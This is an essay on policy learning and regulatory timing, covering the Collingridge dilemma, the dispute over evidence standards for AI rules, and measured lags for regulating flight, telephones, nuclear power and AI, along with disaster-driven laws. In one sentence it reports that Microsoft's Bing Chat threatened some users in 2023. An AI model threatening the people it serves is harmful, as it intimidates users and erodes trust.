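# How Societies Learn to Govern New Technologies, and What That Predicts for AI Regulation

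## What policy learning is and why its timing matters

Political scientists use the term "policy learning" for a lasting change, caused by experience or evidence, in what policymakers believe about a problem or its remedies. New technologies make this harder because there is little experience to learn from. Governments had to decide what to do about cars and nuclear power before anyone had lived with them for long, and they now have to do the same with artificial intelligence (AI).

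Accounts of policy learning usually start with the American political scientist Hugh Heclo, whose *Modern Social Politics in Britain and Sweden* (1974) compared how the two countries made social policy. Heclo argued that politics grows out of uncertainty as well as power. Governments "power", he wrote, but "they also puzzle". *Policy learning and policy change* (Moyson, Scholten and Weible, 2017) quotes at length the passage in which he describes this uncertainty as "men collectively wondering what to do". Heclo thought that political scientists of the time, who mostly explained policy by conflict and power, left out half of what went on.

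### Laws without learning, learning without laws

Either of the two activities can happen without the other, as American policy on natural disasters shows. Specialists broadly agree that limiting damage in advance, through building codes and controls on land use, is worthwhile. They call this mitigation, and Congress wrote it into the Stafford Act of 1988, the main federal law on disaster relief. Yet Birkland points out in *Lessons of Disaster* that the act released the money only after a disaster had struck, and from 1988 to mid-1996 mitigation spending came to less than 2 percent of spending on general relief. In 2000 Congress added a programme for work before disasters, but Birkland still judged that officials' behaviour had not changed, since handing out relief quickly won them more political credit than preventing damage. The opposite happened with earthquakes outside California, where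 professionals knew of the danger but state governments did little planning and seldom wrote building codes with earthquakes in mind.

Moyson and colleagues give several reasons why learning so rarely leads to new policy. Ideology and interest often override what people have found out. What one official learns also has to spread through an organisation, whose rules may block it. Policy can also change for reasons unrelated to learning, such as a new governing coalition or pressure from another state. Even a "lessons learned" report is poor evidence of learning. According to *Thomas A. Birkland*, a Scholars Strategy Network page summarising his research, Birkland argued in 2009 that officials often write such reports in haste and for political purposes, and called them "fantasy documents".

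Scholars disagree about how to define learning. Hall (1990), in *Policy paradigms, social learning and the state*, defined it as a conscious effort by governments to revise a policy's aims or workings in light of past experience and new information, and took a resulting change of policy as the sign that learning had happened. This test is convenient because statutes are easy to look up, but it misses learning that doesn't lead to action and tempts researchers to find learning behind every new law. Bennett and Howlett (1992), in *The lessons of learning*, pointed out that if policy change is the only evidence of learning, then learning cannot also explain the change. Dunlop and Radaelli (2018), in *Does Policy Learning Meet the Standards of an Analytical Framework*, define learning as the updating of beliefs about public policy, and the new beliefs may be wrong. This definition better separates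 learning from action, though beliefs are much harder to observe than statutes.

Learning can also come after the action. Dunlop and Radaelli describe how, under extreme surprise, decision-makers act on quick associations between a signal and an outcome, without working out what caused what. They come to understand later, as feedback comes in. Research on the euro crisis found this sequence. A government that legislates in a hurry may therefore still learn something, but we can't infer from the date of the law when, or whether, it did.

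### Tools, goals and tactics

In *Policy Learning and Failure* (1992), the political scientist Peter May distinguished kinds of learning by what policymakers learn, and most later writers use his distinctions. Suppose a town council puts up warning signs on a street where cars go too fast, sees no effect, then tries a raised crossing and finds that drivers slow down. The councillors have learned about tools, which May calls instrumental learning. If they had always assumed that the street was there to keep traffic moving, and after some years of complaints come to think of it as a place where people live, they have learned about goals, which he calls social learning. *Fostering Policy Learning* (May, 1999) describes the two more simply as learning about "what is desired and what works".

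Now suppose a councillor's plan for the crossing fails in the autumn, and the councillor brings it back in the spring with forty parents in the public seats and wins. The councillor has learned about tactics, which May calls political learning. It can decide whether the crossing gets built without anyone on the council changing their mind about speeding. It falls outside policy learning as defined above, but the two are easy to confuse in legislative histories. When a bill fails and a narrower version passes a year later, the sponsors may have learned something about the danger, or only how to win enough votes.

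Hall makes a finer distinction, with three orders of change that range from adjusting a policy tool's settings to changing the policy's goal. Bennett and Howlett compare five rival theories and add that different people do each kind of learning. Officials learn how to run their own organisations, networks of specialists learn which programmes work, and much wider communities take part when the basic ideas behind a policy change. Saying that a government has learned is therefore imprecise without specifying who learned what.

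### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge, gives the classic account of why timing is difficult. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know what to change, and by the time they know, change has become slow and costly. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes Collingridge's own summary of the first half of the argument: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

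The example was the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the scale of the air pollution that followed, or lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain and the car is very hard to change, partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. There are also political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, emphasises the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. The benefits of an innovation tend to come immediately and go to particular people, while the harms arrive late and are spread thinly, so its defenders organise first.

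Technology Liberation Front treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the "pacing problem", the complaint that technology moves faster than law. The two overlap, but speed alone would not solve Collingridge's problem. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have kept up with the car in 1908, but it would not have known to regulate lead.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that a government needs some estimate of the harm to decide how much to spend on it. Collingridge says the government cannot have that estimate. Croy responds by treating foresight as a matter of degree. The electric car was new in 1990, but forecasters could say far more about its consequences than anyone could have said about the petrol car's in 1908.

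The record since the 1970s mostly supports Croy on this. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have often managed risk well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits known pollutants. They have also done well where a small number of competent operators can build precautions into equipment and routine, as in civil aviation. They have done worse with newly identified ways of causing harm, with harms that depend on how people and politicians react, and with technologies that are broad, loosely defined capabilities. AI looks a lot like the last of these and partly like the other two. Even in the successful cases, regulators usually lagged before catching up, which is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is reversible.

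In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) suggest that the case for a strong measure can get weaker as evidence comes in. Closing a border, for example, does the most good before an epidemic has spread, when information is poor, and does little good by the time the information is excellent. If some AI risks behave this way, a government that waits may have strong evidence for a measure only once it no longer works. Timing matters because it limits both what a government can know when it acts and what it can still change.

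### The dispute over waiting for evidence

In 2024 this dilemma arose in California over SB 1047, a bill aimed at severe risks from advanced AI models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of the mass-casualty harms the bill was meant to prevent. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI cannot be checked against past data, and that governments should not act on them.

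This position deserves serious consideration. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) cites earlier work finding that attempts to make laws future-proof tend to fail and that pre-emptive bans tend to hurt a field in the long run. Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct also counts against sweeping rules based on a guess.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before regulating can block the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies hold much of the relevant information and publish what suits them. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A clean record is weak evidence of safety, since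 the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986.

Their remedy depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks or report serious incidents. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is the reason to have process rules. They list fifteen evidence-seeking measures, most of them requirements to document something, and check seven jurisdictions against the list as of February 2025. The European Union had nine in full, and the United States had one, a government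 institute for AI safety.

The distinction is more convincing than the historical comparison that accompanies it. Casper and colleagues compare 1965 testimony on tobacco with the letter from Lofgren and others. The wording is similar, but by 1965 there was a large body of data on smokers who had died, while the letter disputed harms that nobody had yet observed. They also complain that five of the seventeen researchers did not disclose ties to industry, which is a fair complaint but does not bear on the argument itself. The two camps are closer than they sound, since Bommasani's group also wanted a registry and incident reporting, but did not say whether regulators should compel anyone to take part. The remaining disagreement is mostly about compulsion and the burden it imposes. Casper and colleagues offer little evidence about that burden, and call the harm from some misdirected paperwork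 practically negligible without measuring it. Even so, they have the better answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because demanding proof without a means of collecting it amounts to choosing to act late, when control is expensive.

### Seven explanations, and what a prediction must contain

That quarrel is about when governments should act. Political scientists have seven main explanations of when they do.

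One explanation of policy change is that it follows a focusing event, a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. Another, John Kingdon's, is that policy changes in a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. A third is that institutional friction, the difficulty of getting a demand through votes, vetoes and procedure to a decision, keeps policy nearly still until it shifts in a punctuation, a large and sudden change after a long run of small ones. Others see mostly gradual change, as governments add new rules on top of old ones (layering), put old rules to new uses (conversion) or leave them alone while circumstances change (drift). Some scholars emphasise epistemic communities, networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem's causes and the right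 policy, and who persuade governments to adopt it. Those who study policy diffusion emphasise the influence of other governments, because one government's choice changes the likelihood that another will make the same choice. The last explanation is that policy changes when one advocacy coalition, a group of officials, firms, researchers and campaigners who share basic beliefs and work together for years, defeats another and establishes its own policy paradigm, the shared ideas that define what the policy is for.

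Expert persuasion involves learning almost by definition. But a government may copy its neighbour's law without learning anything, and legislators can pass a statute after a disaster without changing their beliefs.

A useful explanation has to make predictions that could fail. Dunlop and Radaelli make observable implications one of their four tests for a framework of this kind. A claim about timing therefore needs a trigger, an expected delay, and an observation that would count against it. An invented example is that if an AI system causes an accident that kills ten or more people in a democracy, the national legislature will pass a binding rule within eighteen months. This prediction fails if eighteen months pass without a binding rule, even if the legislature holds hearings. By contrast, "AI rules will come after a disaster" does not define a disaster or set a deadline, so no length of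 delay would count against it.

The delay has two parts, measured from different starting points. The recognition lag runs from the appearance of a technology or capability to a government's first formal mention of it, and the response lag runs from that mention to the first binding rule. A country can have a short recognition lag and a long response lag, or the reverse.

Triggers are harder to pin down, because governments seldom write them into law. Kolt and colleagues found that none of the main AI frameworks specifies what information would prompt a revision. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the EU add to its list of high-risk uses, but it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before doing so. Kolt and colleagues do not think this is necessarily a fault, since rules that try to foresee every case tend to break down. But anyone forecasting a change in the rules has to say what would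 trigger it.

A government can also act as predicted without having learned anything, so a claim that it has learned needs a separate test. Bennett and Howlett set a demanding one, which is to show that the policy would not have changed without the learning. A more modest test is to check whether officials still hold the new belief and still spend money on it after news coverage has faded.

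## How long new technologies have waited for rules

The recognition lag runs from the day a technology or capability appears (T0) to the day a government first formally mentions it (T1). The response lag runs from T1 to the day of the first binding rule (T2). The total lag runs from T0 to T2.

For ChatGPT in the European Union, T0 is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released it. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. If that proposal counts as T1, the recognition lag is minus 19 months. The act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, began to apply on 2 August 2025. If that date is T2, the response lag is 51 months and the total lag is 32 months.

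A negative recognition lag, in which a government framework predates the first documented failure, is not necessarily evidence of foresight. The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no provisions for general-purpose models, and legislators added a chapter on them only after ChatGPT appeared. Failure First's *How long does it take for a government to respond* describes a dataset of AI safety failures that contains four similar cases of negative lag. In each case, the framework was generic and its drafters had not foreseen the particular attack.

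### Flight, the telephone and nuclear energy

The United States is usually said to have taken 23 years to regulate powered flight, 58 to regulate the telephone and about 4 to regulate nuclear energy. These figures roughly match the official records, but each depends on start and end dates that someone else could reasonably have chosen differently.

The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903, and President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, 22 years and five months later. According to FAA (2012), a short history by the US aviation regulator, the act told the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots and certify aircraft, but the first regulations came out only on 31 December. The wait for binding federal rules was therefore almost exactly 23 years. The wait for a dedicated agency was almost 55 years. *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*, by the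 U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, records that the FAA's first administrator took the oath on 1 November 1958.

The telephone figure changes much more, from 58 years to 34. The longer count runs from Alexander Graham Bell's patent, which National Archives' *Drawing for Improvements in Telegraphy* dates to 7 March 1876, to the creation of the Federal Communications Commission on 19 June 1934. But the new commission took over work that the Interstate Commerce Commission had done since 1910, according to National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The shorter count ends that year, when the U.S. Congress passed *An Act To create a commerce court* (1910), which made interstate telephone companies common carriers, a legal class that already included the railways, and required their charges to be "just and reasonable".

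Indiana was faster still. In April 1885 its legislature capped the rent of a single telephone at three dollars a month, in an act that the state's chief justice quoted the next year (Niblack, in *Hockett v. State*). The act carried penalties, and Uhle's *Statutes Relating to Telephone Companies* describes the conviction of a telephone owner in Vincennes who had tried to get round the cap by adding a rental charge for use by "nonsubscribers", payable even if none of them ever used the telephone. The legislature repealed the act in February 1889, but if a short-lived state law counts, the telephone waited nine years for rules.

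Counts of how long nuclear energy waited for rules usually start on 2 December 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago. They end on 1 August 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act was signed, according to the Department of Energy. That act was about keeping control of a weapon. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that it created a virtual government monopoly and did not allow private commercial use. Congress first ordered safety rules for civilian uses in a 1954 act, nearly twelve years after Fermi's reactor. The same act let companies into the business, so the lag is about zero if counted from the start of commercial nuclear power. An act of October 1974 created a separate safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the commission's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2024).

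| Start (T0) | Possible end (T2) | Total lag |
|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 22 years 5 months |
| | First federal air regulations, December 1926 | 23 years |
| | First FAA administrator, 1958 | 54 years 10 months |
| Telephone patent, 1876 | Indiana's cap on rents in force, July 1885 | 9 years 4 months |
| | Federal common-carrier law, 1910 | 34 years 3 months |
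| | Federal Communications Commission, 1934 | 58 years 3 months |
| First reactor, 1942 | Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | 3 years 8 months |
| | Civilian safety mandate, 1954 | 11 years 9 months |
| | Act creating a separate regulator, 1974 | 31 years 10 months |

The telephone fits both a model that predicts decades of delay and one that predicts a quick response, depending on which start date and kind of rule one chooses. A forecast about AI therefore has to specify its start date and kind of rule in advance.

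### The AI record to the end of 2025

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum applied the three dates to AI. The analysis covers six milestones in language models, self-driving cars and protein prediction across four jurisdictions (the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and China) through the end of 2025. China was the fastest to adopt a binding rule for every milestone that had received one, taking 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 for GPT-4. For self-driving cars, China took 9.5 months and the United States took 24. None of the four had a binding rule specifically for protein-prediction tools such as AlphaFold 2. The United States and the United Kingdom had too few completed cases to calculate a median.

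Both Chinese language-model lags end on 15 August 2023, when the country's interim measures on generative AI took effect. That was 258 days after ChatGPT's release and 154 days after GPT-4's, so the published lags are correct. The analysis puts the draft of those measures at roughly 170 days after ChatGPT, but regulators published it on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT and only four weeks after GPT-4. The five-month lag for GPT-4 is therefore poor evidence that regulators reacted quickly to it, since drafting was probably well under way when the model came out, and any model released later but before the measures took effect would show an even shorter lag.

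For the EU, the wait depends on what counts as binding. The analysis treats the AI Act as "finalized" 373 days after ChatGPT's release, but negotiators had only reached a political agreement on that date, 8 December 2023, and it bound no company. The act entered into force 20 months after the release. Its duties for general-purpose models applied after 32 months, and under the original timetable the Commission could begin fining the makers of such models after 44. If an order by one national authority under older law counts, Italy's privacy regulator had acted within about four months. The American figure of 334 days has the same weakness. It measures the time to President Biden's executive order, which required reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it was in force for even less time than Indiana's telephone law.

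The analysis also gives two medians for China, 10.2 months and 31 months. The larger one comes from a "collapsed milestone analysis", which seems to merge all the milestones of one technology into a single case. The dates fit this reading. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, an earlier language model, on 28 May 2020, and China's rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, took effect 31 months later, on 10 January 2023. If that is the single language-model case, the other two cases are self-driving cars, at nine and a half months, and protein prediction, which still has no rules, so the median is 31 months. The EU's figure also rises, from at least 32 months to at least 62, and 62 months is the time from the GPT-3 paper to August 2025.

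If this reconstruction is right, the median wait for rules on a new technology in China was about 31 months, while the 10.2-month median is closer to the wait for a new model in a country that has already begun to regulate earlier ones. The 10.2-month figure also counts language models several times. The 31-month figure is the better measure of how governments respond to something new, although it rests on three cases.

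The forum analysis concludes that AI has waited less time for rules than earlier technologies did. That may be true, but the analysis counts from the first working machine for flight and from a particular product for AI. The EU's AI Act came into force almost twelve years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current wave of AI. That is longer than Indiana took to regulate the telephone. The analysis acknowledges that no peer-reviewed study has compared AI with past technologies by one consistent method.

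Comparisons between governments are more reliable than the comparison with history, because the start date is the same for every government. China, where regulators face few vetoes, had binding rules on generative AI within nine months of ChatGPT's release, while the EU's duties for generative AI models took 32 months to apply. In most places, the response lag made up most of the wait. Models of regulation therefore need to account for why governments that notice the same thing at about the same time differ so much in how long they take to act.

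### Cases that are still waiting

When a study ends on a fixed date, some governments have not yet made a rule. If a capability appeared 30 months before that date and still had no rule when the study ended, its lag is more than 30 months by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such a case right-censored.

Dropping cases where regulators still cannot act leaves mostly the fast responses, because the slowest are the most likely to be unfinished. Failure First collected 90 safety failures documented between 2013 and early 2026, from biased sentencing software to attacks on robots. Regulators had gained the power to act in only nine. The shortest wait was 65 days, for a Waymo recall after a near miss with a school bus, and the longest was 3,008 days. The reported median of 5.6 years uses only those nine. The project discloses the other 81, but their waits are known only to exceed the time observed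 so far, and some of those failures are recent, so the median for all 90 is still unknown. The project's comparison with aviation, where regulators take one to three years to approve a new aircraft, is also unequal because an aviation authority already has its powers when the application arrives.

The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses every case for as long as it was observed. Each time a rule arrives, the method multiplies the share of cases still without a rule by 1 − d/n, where n is the number waiting just before and d is the number that get a rule at that moment. Suppose three of six capabilities get rules after 6, 12 and 24 months, and the other three have waited 10, 30 and 36 months without one when the study ends.

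| Month | What happens | Waiting just before | Share still without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A rule arrives | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 10 | Observation ends for one case | 5 | 83% |
| 12 | A rule arrives | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 24 | A rule arrives | 3 | 63% × 2/3 = 42% |
| 30 and 36 | Observation ends for the last two | 2, then 1 | 42% |

The share falls below half at month 24, so the estimated median is 24 months. Dropping the three unfinished cases would lower it to 12 and make these governments look twice as fast as they are. Similarly, dropping China's unfinished protein case would lower its median from 31 months to about 20, based on the remaining two cases. The United States and the United Kingdom have no median in the AI data because their shares never fall to half.

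The method assumes that cases still without a rule are as likely to get one as the rest. This is doubtful here because governments may never write a rule specifically for protein prediction, for example. The cases are also not independent when a single law covers several milestones.

ChatGPT had been available for 37 months by the end of 2025, so any government that passes its first rule after that will have a lag of more than 37 months. If researchers count only governments that have passed rules, governments will therefore seem to be slowing down as more of them act. Including governments without rules from the start avoids this problem, because their long waits are already in the data.

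An end date can also move after the law has passed. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply in December 2027 at the earliest, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. This lengthens the response lag from 63 months to at least 79 if it runs from the 2021 proposal to the day the duties apply, but doesn't change it if it ends when the act entered into force. American state laws raise the same problem as Indiana, since a statute in one state ends the country's wait only if a state law counts as T2.

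### Speed and quality

These numbers don't measure how good the rules were. Congress took under four years to pass a nuclear statute, yet in 1954 it made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both regulating nuclear safety and promoting the industry. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The commission kept both jobs for twenty years. Walker and Wellock judge that the two proved incompatible and that the conflict gradually undermined public confidence in the commission's safety work.

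It would be better to measure the adequacy of rules directly, but there is no accepted way to do it. Most of the available indexes count activity. Stanford's AI Index tracks laws and legislative debates, and AGORA, a collection at Georgetown University, catalogues more than 950 governance documents. Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, distinguishes what regulators do, how companies behave in response and whether the original problem shrinks, and argues that the last is nearly always the best indicator. For AI it is also the hardest to observe, because success often means that something did not happen and most of the rules are too new to have had much effect. Governments also want different things from their rules. The EU emphasises rights, the United States innovation and China state control, so a law that the EU considers adequate may look like a failure to the United States.

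Banking regulators addressed a similar problem with the Basel accords, which turn the vague aim of keeping banks safe into a ratio of capital to risky assets that an auditor can check. AI has no equivalent, but possible targets include how quickly a regulator opens investigations and how many serious incidents occur per hour of use. Such a ratio can still mislead. The British bank Northern Rock reported more capital than the rules required in the summer of 2007, but its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money that September.

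There is little evidence on European AI rules. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists over two rounds in mid-2024. The panel largely agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful as the technology changes will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details. If the panel was right, much of what makes a rule adequate happens after T2, when the measured lag ends. But this was expert opinion, gathered before any of the AI Act's duties applied, and industry supplied only two of the 22 responses in the first round and one of the 19 in the second.

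## Learning from disasters

When rules arrive after a long wait, the most familiar explanation is that a disaster prompted them. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) traces this pattern back to the nineteenth century, when workplace safety rules came after mining accidents, compulsory safety equipment after train crashes, and public health systems after cholera. Some cases fit well, but most disasters do not change the law, so to be useful the model has to identify which ones do, and how soon.

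### From event to law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has done the most to turn this idea into a model. *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) extends the term "focusing event" to events that are only potentially harmful, but still requires the public and officials to learn of them at almost the same time. The timing matters because companies and regulators often know about a danger years before anyone else, and can settle among themselves how seriously to take it. They have no such head start when a tanker runs aground, because the public sees the pictures the same evening.

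The next step in Birkland's model is attention. A legislature can deal with only a few subjects at once, so it has to set another aside to take up a disaster. The amount of attention depends on news coverage, the deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many groups speak up about it, and whether they attack or defend existing policy. More attention usually means more criticism.

After a disaster, people argue about blame. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989, the competing explanations were an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. The restaurant chain Jack in the Box blamed its suppliers when its hamburgers poisoned customers, and the airline ValuJet blamed a contractor when one of its planes crashed. These explanations matter because each implies a different remedy. Blaming a drunken captain leads to testing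 captains, while blaming the tanker's single hull leads to rebuilding the fleet, which costs far more.

After a disaster, groups that want a particular remedy have a new reason to mobilise, and so do the groups that would have to pay for it. The *Introduction* to *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) describes how agencies, legislative committees and often an official commission meanwhile investigate the causes and ask whether better policy would have prevented the disaster. Finally, someone has to write a bill, or find an existing one, and get it passed.

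This sequence can stop at any point. Journalists may lose interest before investigators publish their report, or the investigators may find no one to blame. Balleisen estimates that the full sequence often takes a decade or more, because causes are hard to establish and rules are hard to write and apply. Some governments adopt cosmetic measures that only hide their inaction.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and reactors

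In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared four kinds of disaster to find out why some change policy more than others. It made a large difference whether an organised group of specialists already existed and knew what it wanted. According to Reda, in *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, Birkland did not find that events affecting more people put more pressure on politicians.

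Earthquakes and hurricanes show this best, since they can do similar damage. California passed a law on the safety of school buildings after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, it passed laws on hospitals, on building near faults and on instruments to measure strong shaking. Birkland attributes two of California's 1986 laws to an earthquake in Mexico City. Only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, had a comparable influence on state policy. Congress set up a programme to reduce earthquake hazards in 1977 but did not set up a similar one for windstorms until 2004.

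Seismologists founded a professional society in 1906, and structural engineers joined them from the 1930s. By the mid-1970s they had an ally in Frank Press, later President Carter's science adviser. Meteorologists forecast hurricanes, but few people pressed for stronger buildings. Reda quotes Birkland's judgement that the hurricane field "contains no discernible advocacy coalition", so politicians just handed out money after each storm.

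Testimony to Congress follows the same pattern. Witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief, as did witnesses on hurricanes, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind. But witnesses who discussed earthquakes in general talked mainly about the federal programme for reducing the hazard. Birkland found a similar contrast in the *New York Times* between January 1990 and October 2002. Of the paper's 345 earthquake stories, 210 appeared when there was no current earthquake to report, while only 13 of its 376 hurricane stories appeared without a current storm. Earthquake specialists kept the subject under discussion between disasters, so they had proposals ready when the next earthquake struck.

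This comparison can't prove that organisation made the difference, because earthquakes and hurricanes differ in other ways. Earthquakes strike without warning, which makes people more afraid of them and keener to prepare. Large earthquakes had also struck California repeatedly, while large hurricanes were rarer in any one place. Engineers can strengthen buildings against shaking, but protection from hurricanes often means forbidding people to build on the coast.

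An organised profession does not guarantee that a lesson lasts, either. In 1997 the federal disaster agency started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. An earthquake near Seattle in February 2001 did relatively little damage there, and supporters gave the project much of the credit. The Bush administration still closed it that year, calling it ineffective. Some members of Congress protested, but few local champions did. Birkland uses Peter May's phrase "policy without publics" to describe disaster prevention, because specialists care about it a great deal but hardly anyone else votes on it.

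Oil spills and nuclear accidents have the opposite problem, since organised groups fight over both. Birkland found that the outcome depends partly on how visible the damage is. The Exxon Valdez left oil on the beaches, and Congress acted. The effects of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were mostly invisible, and the two sides had already made up their minds about nuclear power. That accident had less concrete results.

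### American drug law, 1906 to 1962

American drug regulation is the standard example of laws written in response to disasters. Congress rewrote it twice, each time after a scandal about a medicine. The earlier law was the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which passed partly because of *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat-packing industry. The act punished the sale of adulterated or falsely labelled products but did not require companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

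By the early 1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was collecting products that it had no authority under the act to take off the market. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, lists an eyelash dye that injured several women's eyes and blinded at least one, a worthless diabetes cure, and Radithor, a tonic containing radium that slowly killed its users. A reporter called the collection "The American Chamber of Horrors". A bill to replace the old law reached Congress in 1933 but sat there for five years, so the harm these products had already done was not enough to get it passed.

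In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, as a liquid that would appeal to children. It had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, without testing the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act did not require drugs to be safe, so the FDA had to seize the medicine on the ground that the word "elixir" in its name falsely implied that it contained alcohol. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known.

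In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) question a simple version of this story, which they call the tragedy narrative. In it, a dramatic event exposes a market failure, the public is outraged, and politicians regulate. This narrative is now commonplace among scholars. Its "tragedies" include a novel, a gas leak that killed people in one night, and an epidemic of birth defects that emerged over years. If the term covers things this different, one can find a tragedy before almost any law.

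The sources that Carpenter and Sin consulted also show that Senate committees held hearings on the bill in December 1933, February and March 1934 and March 1935, and that a House committee followed that summer, all before anyone took the elixir. The deaths therefore explain why the act passed in 1938 and not later. They also seem to explain its most important provision, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, since the FDA's account of the changes it had wanted earlier does not include this. They don't explain the sections on cosmetics, medical devices, factory inspections and food standards, which the agency had sought for years.

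Some of this was policy learning in the strict sense. The requirement for proof of safety before sale addressed the actual cause of the deaths, and it is still in force. The next reform is a less clear example. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of children in Europe, Australia and elsewhere were born with severe defects because their mothers had taken thalidomide, a sedative. Few American children were affected, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used the 1938 act to hold up the drug's approval. The story made the front pages in the United States in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed amendments to the act on 10 October, less than three months later.

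The main change in 1962 was that companies had to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. But the problem with thalidomide was its safety, and its effectiveness as a sedative was not in dispute. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, chiefly about high prices, and had already drafted a bill. Congress dropped most of his price measures but kept the requirement for proof of effectiveness. It was probably a good rule, but it came from Kefauver's hearings, and it passed because of the thalidomide disaster.

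### Exxon Valdez, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

American oil spill law had a similar history. Eisner (2014) explains in *Crisis, Policy Learning, and the Emergence of a Regime* that a blowout off Santa Barbara in 1969 led to a new liability law within about a year, but that by the 1980s the country had four federal statutes with four separate clean-up funds. Congress had worked on a single comprehensive law since 1975, according to the record of a 1999 U.S. House hearing. Oil companies, shippers and insurers wanted one national limit on what a polluter had to pay. Most states set no limit, and senators from coastal states blocked any bill that would override state law. The deadlock persisted even though everyone involved understood the problem.

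The Exxon Valdez ran aground on 24 March 1989. The main federal clean-up fund held $4 million, and Exxon was spending about $1 million a day. President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on 18 August 1990, almost 17 months later. The act merged the existing federal funds into a larger one paid for by a tax of five cents a barrel, as Congress had done for toxic waste sites ten years earlier. It required double hulls on tankers and plans for a worst-case spill. It also left the states free to impose unlimited liability, because the disaster had made it very hard for the industry to keep insisting on a national limit.

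Eisner reports that oil spills in American waters fell 84 percent, from an average of 11.86 million gallons a year in 1973–1990 to 1.9 million in 1991–2009, even though the later period includes nearly 10 million gallons spilled after two hurricanes in 2005. Tanker spills fell worldwide over the same decades, so the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 can't explain the whole decline, but this is still better evidence of a successful lesson than most disasters provide. The lesson was also narrow. The act's new technical requirements applied mostly to ships, and the next great American spill, in 2010, came from a drilling rig, Deepwater Horizon. In 2014 Balleisen asked whether the response to that spill had been merely cosmetic.

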